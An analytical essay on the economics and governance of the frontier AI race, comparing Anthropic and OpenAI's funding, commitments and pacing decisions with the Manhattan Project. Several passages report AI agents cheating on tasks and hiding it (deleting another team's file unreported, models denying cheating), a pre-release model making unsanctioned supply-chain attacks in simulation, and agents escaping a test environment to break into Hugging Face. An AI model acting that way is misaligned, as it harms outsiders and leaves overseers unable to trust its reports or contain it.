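Private money speeds up a lab's work through a cycle. The lab announces a better model, customers buy more, and investors pay more for its shares because they expect the growth to continue. The lab then sells shares and signs contracts for chips and data centres. The extra computing power lets it train a stronger model and serve more customers. Anthropic hopes to speed up this cycle by having its models do more of the research that produces their successors. According to Mowshowitz, this is the core of its business plan, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

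Some of the AI laboratories' investors are also their suppliers. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. They make or rent out the hardware that AI runs on, so some of their money will probably return to them as orders. OpenAI has had a similar arrangement with Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and a major shareholder. Close to half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

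Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments. As an illustration, if the $895 billion came due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $7.5 billion a month, while its third-quarter revenue averaged only $5.7 billion a month. On that schedule, it would owe $45 billion during a six-month delay to its next model.

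Bills that are due whether or not a lab waits should affect its decision to wait only if it might be unable to pay them. Anthropic needs much higher revenue to meet its commitments, and it may not earn that revenue if customers leave for a better model. A lab with large commitments might go bankrupt if it fell behind, while one with few fixed costs could shrink and survive. In terms of the race models, the contracts raise a lab's enmity because they reduce what it would keep after losing.

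The contracts do leave some room to slow down, because the same chips can train new models or serve customers. Compute is so scarce that Anthropic may have to limit usage or delay taking on new customers, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. A lab that cut back its research could therefore sell the spare capacity, at least while its existing model remained competitive. Slowing down would then cost the lab the sales it lost to a better model, rather than its whole compute bill.

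Anthropic could also stay flexible by renting compute for short periods, but it said that compute bought this way "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, and it blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on these short-term commitments. A lab that wants cheaper compute therefore has to accept contracts that are harder to cancel. This may be one reason why, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did the same.

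The Manhattan Project also had huge fixed costs, but it did not have to earn them back. In September 1945 the Army shut down one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and much of another, because it had more efficient ways to enrich uranium. Thousands of people lost their jobs, but the closures put the US government at no risk of bankruptcy.

### What fundraising tells competitors

To sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to disclose its accounts to everyone. Its prospectus runs to 240,000 words, about 30 percent of them on risks, according to Chakravorti's *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). Competitors could learn its profit margins, how much price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters (about $600 million), and how much computing capacity it had reserved. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* had earlier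 counted a little over $180 billion of compute commitments from the company's own announcements. The total in the prospectus was nearly five times as large, though it also covers some other spending. By contrast, Engel, whose subcommittee approved much of the Manhattan Project's money, had to threaten an investigation before the War Department considered showing him the cost of the project's roads.

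A prospectus contains more information about a lab's business than about its science. Revenue comes from models already on sale, so it is a poor guide to the next model. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. However, a competitor could not copy the methods from that description.

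The compute figures probably matter more, since they suggest how much a lab could train and sell in future. A competitor that sees them may hurry to reserve its own capacity before suppliers run out. In the model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, accurate information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. Large compute purchases seem more likely to speed it up. Funding plans can have the same effect. When Anthropic began the process of going public in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that the company's lead might be short-lived because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

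Labs that need money also have a reason to exaggerate, because a higher growth rate supports a higher valuation. In late September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. About a week later, Mills (2026) gave a figure of $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so $70 billion would have meant about $5.8 billion in September alone, more than half of what OpenAI earned in the whole quarter. The lower figure implies about $4.2 billion, which is much more consistent with growth of nearly 50 percent a quarter.

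Accounts differ on where the mistaken $70 billion figure came from. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributed it to OpenAI, while the headline of Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, attributed it to the company's investors. Either way, competitors overestimated OpenAI's sales for more than a week. OpenAI then said it expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

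Listing on a stock exchange should make such exaggeration less common. Under US law, a company is liable for important false statements in its prospectus even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. Outsiders usually see a private company's figures only through leaks. A secret weapons program is even harder to check, and its managers may have strong reasons to tell their superiors that the work is going well. However, because the Manhattan Project's budget was hidden, its leaders had no reason to exaggerate their progress in public.

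### Whether investors can stop a lab

Supporters of private AI development can argue that a company must keep convincing investors, whereas a government can fund a failing program with taxes. If that is right, a fall in the stock market should slow the labs. The autumn of 2026 provided a partial test of this prediction.

By November the AI industry was trying to recover from a turbulent period in the markets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026). Yet Anthropic priced its IPO on 18 November at $83 a share, above its expected range, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares began trading the next day and closed at $97, even though the main US indexes hit seven-month lows that day.

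Anthropic's shares soon fell, and on 24 November they dropped below $76, a third below their peak of $115. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported the fall and found no clear cause. Reuters noted that investors widely treated Anthropic as a stand-in for the AI industry, so the fall might have worried other AI companies. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out compute, fell by about 8 percent the same day, according to Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026).

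But Anthropic had already received its money, and it does not have to return any when one investor sells shares to another at a lower price. A low price hurts only when the company next sells shares. To raise $100 billion, Anthropic would have to issue 1.20 billion shares at $83 each, or 1.32 billion at $76, about 9 percent more. Existing shareholders would dislike that, but it would hardly stop a training run. Unhappy shareholders also cannot simply vote for a slower pace, because the founders hold just over half of the general vote.

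A longer slump would have a greater effect. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sales added about $118 billion before fees. Together these would cover about 30 percent of its $895 billion in commitments. The rest must come from customers, lenders or new shareholders. The company could survive a bad year in the markets, but it would probably need much higher sales to survive a bad decade.

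OpenAI depends more on new investment. The first $11 billion of its current funding round would cover only about one quarter's operating loss, although the $122 billion round it announced in March would cover about eleven more quarters if all of it arrived in cash. Alphabet and Meta can use their advertising profits instead, and SpaceX's IPO in June raised $75 billion, according to CBS News. A long slump would therefore force some labs out before it stopped the race, and might leave the remaining labs with a larger share of the prize.

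Investors also respond to financial risk, which is a poor guide to safety. They were worried that autumn about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. A lab with excellent sales would have had little trouble raising money even if it was dangerous, and poor sales might have forced a careful lab to close. Financial trouble can even lead a lab to rush, because it needs its next product sooner when it is short of cash.

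Governments sometimes cut off money for weapons. In 2005 the US Congress refused to fund further work on the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a proposed bomb for destroying underground bunkers, and the Bush administration dropped its request. Members of Congress knew what they were paying for, and the country was not racing anyone to build it. Neither was true of Patterson's subcommittees in 1945, and Soviet scientists faced no independent legislature. Public appropriations in peacetime can be a stronger check than the stock market, since legislators can refuse to fund a weapon because it is dangerous, even if it would work.

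## What success pays, and whether it rewards caution

Success in a state weapons program can bring its leaders a promotion, a medal or, under Stalin, their safety. The founders and staff of an AI company can become rich because they own equity, and the company gains revenue and market share. Rewarding people for finishing first encourages haste, while punishing them for failure can make them more careful, but mainly about the failures that would be punished.

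### DuPont's one-dollar fee

General Groves made little money from the atomic bomb. In 1942 he had hoped for a posting overseas, and the Army promoted him to brigadier general when he took on the project instead. He became a major general in 1944. The US government gained far more, since it got a weapon that could help end the war and then a four-year monopoly on it.

DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus one dollar, though it could have asked for a large fee. In the 1930s a Senate committee had investigated arms makers' profits from the First World War, and critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death". The company did not want to face that accusation again. It also gave up any patents from the work, and the government agreed to cover its losses. Groves recalled in his memoir that DuPont received the whole dollar soon after Japan surrendered. Government auditors then asked for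 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term.

These terms gave DuPont no financial reason to finish early, and the government paid for any extra precautions. DuPont's engineers gave the first large reactor 2,004 channels for uranium fuel instead of the 1,500 in the physicists' design. In September 1944 the reactor shut down soon after it started, because xenon, one of its by-products, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. The operators solved the problem by loading fuel into the extra channels. Without them, the Army might have waited many more months for its plutonium.

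This caution protected the supply of plutonium more than it protected the people living near Hanford. Used reactor fuel contains radioactive iodine, half of which decays every eight days, so about 3 percent is left after 40 days and less than 0.05 percent after 90. In 1945 the Army wanted plutonium quickly, so Hanford processed its fuel after shorter waits. A later reconstruction estimated that the plant released about 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947, compared with fewer than 20 from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The government did not disclose the Hanford releases until 1986.

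### Why Arzamas-16 copied the American design

Soviet scientists had more to gain from success than Groves did, and much more to fear from failure. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov that the country, though poor, could afford to let several thousand people live very well, with their own cars and country houses. After the first test succeeded in August 1949, the leading scientists became Heroes of Socialist Labour, one of the highest Soviet honours. They also received money, cars, houses and free education for their children.

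In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway repeats a story about how Beria drew up the list of awards. Those who would have been shot if the bomb had failed became Heroes of Socialist Labour, those who would have received the longest prison terms got the Order of Lenin, and so on. The story may be invented, but the secret police had arrested and shot many Soviet physicists in the 1930s, so the scientists had good reason to take the threat seriously.

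By 1949 Arzamas-16 had its own bomb design, lighter and more powerful than the American one, but it tested a copy of the American design first. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the test in New Mexico and the bombing of Nagasaki had shown that it worked. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work at Arzamas-16, explained decades later that the scientists could not risk a failure because relations with the United States were so tense. They tested their own design in 1951, and it yielded about 38 kilotons, compared with 22 for the copy.

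It is hard to tell how much fear of Beria contributed to this decision. A proven design was also the quickest way to a working bomb, so a scientist who feared only the Americans might have made the same choice. Either way, the caution was about whether the bomb would explode. From 1949 the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their drinking water. The project's leaders kept their awards despite this, though they could have lost their lives if the bomb test had failed.

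### Why a company might release a model early

An AI company can sell a model before it knows how safe the model is and fix some faults later. Some evidence suggests that competition has shortened testing. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the main tests for catastrophic risks from its successor, GPT-4o, into one week to meet a launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers who once had months now sometimes had only days.

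OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, so less time need not mean fewer tests. But a test protects the public only if the company acts on the result. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the pre-release model, with its protective filters off, made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

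*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain when competition leads to premature release. Two firms each have a technology that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm can release its technology, which reveals whether it is safe, or keep testing it. If a released technology proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the damage. If it proves safe, a firm that released first keeps more than half of the market even after its rival enters.

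Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70 percent chance that both technologies are safe and a 30 percent chance that both are unsafe, and that tests are always accurate. The whole market yields a profit of 1 per period, and an unsafe release costs 3 in liability. If both firms release at the same time, they split the profit or the liability equally. An untested release has an expected first-period value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the two firms together would do best to test first. The table shows each firm's expected earnings over both periods.

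| What the firm and its rival do | First firm keeps 90% of the market | First firm keeps 70% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Both release early | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The firm releases early, its rival tests | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| The firm tests, its rival releases early | 0.07 | 0.21 |

If the first firm to release keeps 90 percent of the market, releasing early earns a firm more whatever its rival does. Both firms release early, and each earns 0.25 instead of the 0.35 it would earn if both tested. If the first firm keeps only 70 percent, each firm does better to do whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is testing or releasing early. Choi and his co-authors attribute this second kind of race to the fear of missing out.

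The advantage of being first has a similar effect to the prize share in Gan's formula for the racing hurdle. Choi and colleagues trace this advantage to several causes. An early seller can improve its model with data from users' questions and corrections, and a company can use a better model to help build the next one. Customers may also become locked in, because an AI agent that has learned their habits is hard to replace.

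Competition can instead delay release. If tests are unreliable and the two firms' technologies are very similar, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from the result whether the technologies are safe. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does further damage. That is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but less so for an AI system whose weights anyone can download.

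### Caution in a laboratory race

Economists can calculate when a firm should fear missing out, but people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize.

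The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. They point out that a player who finished behind never faced this risk.

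Under these rules a race should last nine rounds on average, and the actual average was 9.56. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn an average of about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. Two cautious players would therefore earn much more than two incautious ones in the two riskier groups, but participants often chose Unsafe there too.

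The researchers had predicted that people would be more cautious with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and that people with a greater taste for risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's previous move. Depending on the analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

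The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly a quarter, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead seems to have made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an unsafe AI model can hurt people who stood to gain nothing from the race.

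### When customers pay for safety

Customers and investors can punish a careless company quickly, but the prospect of punishment doesn't always prevent the mistake. In February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days after complaints. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was wrong, but the company released the update because other tests and a trial with users had gone well.

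In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) examines how much safety such pressure can produce. A provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for safety training, which makes such accidents less likely.

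The accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the agencies money and they will pay more for it. But the provider bargains with each agency over the fee, so it receives only part of the benefit while paying the full cost of training the model. It may therefore invest too little.

The shortfall can be large. If the agencies pay by subscription and still do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider does only a fraction φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) of the training that would maximise the industry's total profit. Here φ (phi) is the provider's bargaining power, which determines its share of the benefit, and ρ (rho), a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the agencies' tasks. With both at 0.5, the fraction is 0.5², or a quarter.

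The chatbots are not necessarily less safe as a result. As long as the agencies find it worthwhile to do some training of their own, they make up the whole shortfall, though this costs the industry more. The chatbots are less safe if the best amount of training by the provider would have taken the model beyond the level the agencies themselves aim for.

A safer agency has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. But with more competitors, each agency makes fewer sales and so has less to gain from making its chatbot safer.

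Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The main model has only one provider, so it cannot show what happens when several labs race to sell the next AI system. It also assumes that the agencies know how safe the product is, which is often untrue of AI.

### Whether buyers can tell which models are safe

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the companies that make them, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Buyers therefore have to trust the seller or look for independent tests. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing a large collection of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One part of it measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

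Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The test has 25 such scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each version of each scenario five times. The table gives the results for eight of the 20 models compared.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
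|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Buyers could hardly have guessed these differences from the companies' names, since Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8 to 62.8 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the first seven places, also have very high sales. This is consistent with customers paying for honest agents, but they may have wanted only the most capable ones. The tracker is too new to have influenced those sales.

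A low score on one test can also give a buyer too much confidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. A company might train its models to do well on a popular test without making them more honest in general. Gray Swan tries to prevent this by keeping its test questions private.

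Customers have less reason to care about some of Gray Swan's other results. Attackers trying to trick the models into helping with biological weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 2.9 percent of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 6.2 percent. A software company using one of these models gains almost nothing from the stronger safeguards, because a biological attack would probably hurt somebody else.

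### Harms that fall on everyone

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates harms to particular people or places from catastrophes, which would affect about a tenth of humanity, and existential disasters, from which humanity could never fully recover. It also describes how competition and corporate indifference can make all three more likely. Market incentives work best against the smallest harms. A travel agency can change its provider after an accident, but after a catastrophe customers would be too late to punish the company responsible.

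Smaller incidents can also harm people who buy nothing from a lab. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA cites this as a prominent case of the cheating that Gray Swan measures. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the agents, so customers' choices between finished products would not have prevented it.

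Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it and its insurers can afford. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Anthropic's shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. At the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, they would bear at most 15 percent of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster.

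Companies can have the right incentives without paying for all the damage they cause, because they don't receive all the benefits of their products either. In the model of Choi and his co-authors, the right liability for a firm without competitors is D/(1 + C), where D is the total damage and C is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of profit. Paying 15 percent of the damage would be enough only if consumers gained almost six dollars for every dollar of profit. Competition can still make firms release too early at this level of liability. In the earlier example, where the first firm keeps 90 percent of the market, liability would have to rise from 3 to more than 4.2 before each firm would test regardless of what its rival did.

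A very valuable company has a strong selfish reason to avoid destroying itself. Its owners might accept less risk than those of a failing start-up with little left to lose. But they gain if the company grows, and their caution protects them only from their own models. Caution can also drive away customers. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by telling its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic told investors that the dispute might also lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.

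Governments also impose risks on people outside their control. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) applies the same reasoning to states, which may take more risks when others bear part of the harm and a rival could benefit from going first. Voters can punish a government for endangering them only if they know about the danger, and Hanford's neighbours did not know for four decades. From 1990 thousands of them sued DuPont and General Electric, which had taken over the plant from DuPont in 1946, and the litigation lasted until 2015. The government had promised to cover its contractors' losses, so taxpayers paid for the companies' defence and the settlements.

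## Who can order a halt

President Roosevelt could have ended the Manhattan Project at any time. In October 1941 he limited decisions on atomic policy to himself and five advisers, including Bush, Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. From September 1942 a Military Policy Committee of Bush, an Army general and a Navy admiral supervised the work. General Groves carried out the committee's decisions, which he had often proposed himself.

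A group this small could stop work quickly. In November 1942 the committee cancelled the centrifuge, one of several competing methods of enriching uranium, because the others looked more promising. But its job was to deliver a bomb, and no member was responsible for asking whether the country still needed one.

### The danger of igniting the atmosphere

The project's leaders did consider stopping for safety reasons once. At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in July 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release energy and heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in the same way. Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton in person. This scare led to Compton's remark about preferring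 slavery under the Nazis.

Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions and concluded that the air would lose heat too fast to keep burning. Teller later studied the problem in more detail with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Their report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that would escape as radiation. The escaping energy was always greater, but at the least favourable temperature only by a factor of about 1.6. No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature. The three physicists still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. The report is dated August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, although much of the calculation was older.

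Everyone who checked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere was also helping to build it, and secrecy made it hard to ask anyone else. They correctly concluded that it would not, and the physicist who raised the alarm took part in the review. But Compton and Oppenheimer had no procedure for deciding how much risk to accept on behalf of the rest of the world, so they relied on their own judgment.

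### Continuing without a German bomb

Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, followed the armies into Europe to look for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in late 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. They showed that Germany did not have a working reactor, let alone a bomb. Groves wanted confirmation in case the papers were a trick, and he got it the next spring, when Alsos captured the leading German scientists and their uranium.

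Work on the American bomb did not slow down. Goudsmit remembered telling an Army officer that the United States would not have to use its bomb now. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

By then the bomb had other purposes. As early as May 1943 the Military Policy Committee had discussed dropping the first one on the Japanese fleet, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had come to see the Soviet Union as the enemy, though he was speaking at the height of the Cold War and may have exaggerated how early he thought this. The project's leaders also expected an investigation if they had nothing to show for $2 billion.

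Few people on the Manhattan Project knew enough to object. Most workers did not know what they were making, and only a small circle received the intelligence about Germany. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because of that intelligence.

Harry Truman became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945. Groves later described Truman's decision to use the bomb as one of "noninterference" with existing plans. An order of 25 July told the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August, and more as soon as they were ready, so the attack on Nagasaki needed no new decision from the president. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Truman ordered that nobody use it without his express permission, and the atomic attacks stopped at once, although Los Alamos went on making bombs.

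Stalin had at least as much authority over the Soviet project, which also began partly out of fear of a German bomb. He greatly expanded it three months after Germany surrendered, because by then the United States had the bomb.

### Anthropic's founders and trustees

In a company, the chief executive would normally give the order to stop training a model. The board of directors can overrule or replace the chief executive, so whoever elects the board could ultimately decide a dispute over a halt.

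According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and can also remove those directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share expires once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

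| Holder | Voting rights | Influence over a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | Run the company and elect three of the seven directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the other four directors | Can replace directors who refuse to stop, or who insist on stopping |
| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% | Almost none, unless the founders are deadlocked |
| Amazon and Google | None on general matters | None through voting |
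| Employees | Certain limited matters only | Can help the founders overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz |

The Trust cannot order a halt itself. If the founders wanted to continue, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors to overrule the chief executive, or appoint new ones who would. The founders and employees might then side against them. The current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

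Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some protection if they order a halt. The law requires them to consider more than shareholders' profit, so they could defend a costly halt in court. But the law does not specify when they should stop, and only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement.

Mark Zuckerberg could order a halt at Meta because he holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could do the same at Alphabet, where together they hold a majority.

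### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI began with stronger protection against commercial pressure than Anthropic has now. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and OpenAI capped returns and advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Its 2018 charter promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

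In November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

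This was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a lab for safety's sake. A law firm that investigated the dismissal found that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave the staff little explanation. A board that could point to a dangerous model might have kept more support. Still, even with full legal authority, the directors could not make their decision last a week, because the staff could leave and Microsoft could pay them.

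A board also needs to know what the lab is doing before it can order a halt. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control in its restructuring, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

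These powers are more specific than those of the 2023 board, but the pressure not to use them has probably grown. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, so a halt could now cost shareholders much more. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect. Halting a release might not stop the company from training a stronger model or using it internally.

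### What the labs have said about pacing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic has since turned some of the policy's safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI, a research organisation, largely agreed, and thought an honest statement of the company's limits was better than a promise nobody would keep.

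In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause on the condition that several well-funded labs in several countries stopped on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI argued the same week that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was speeding up its own development and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, such a group might be able to take over the whole internet. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

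Amodei asked companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. The only step Anthropic took alone was to promise outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether a lab was keeping its commitments, like bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised similar access.

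Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This suspicion is reasonable because if every lab slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead and so gives up less than a lab that still hopes to overtake it.

On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's October prospectus again indicated that the company would pace its development only with the rest of the industry. Yet five weeks later it slowed down alone, postponing the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's shares rose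 on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A lab that delays only releases can keep improving its models in private.

According to Ortutay, Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also called for legislation. The legislation would block labs from training or releasing models that reached certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. An American law would also restrict Anthropic's domestic competitors, but not Chinese labs.

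### When one lab slows down alone

Anthropic's fear of losing ground is consistent with Gan's model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a version in which one of three labs cuts its research and the other two respond. Each lab starts with half its computing power in research, and the risk of catastrophe starts at 75 percent.

| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow | Share of the common rule's gain |
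|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

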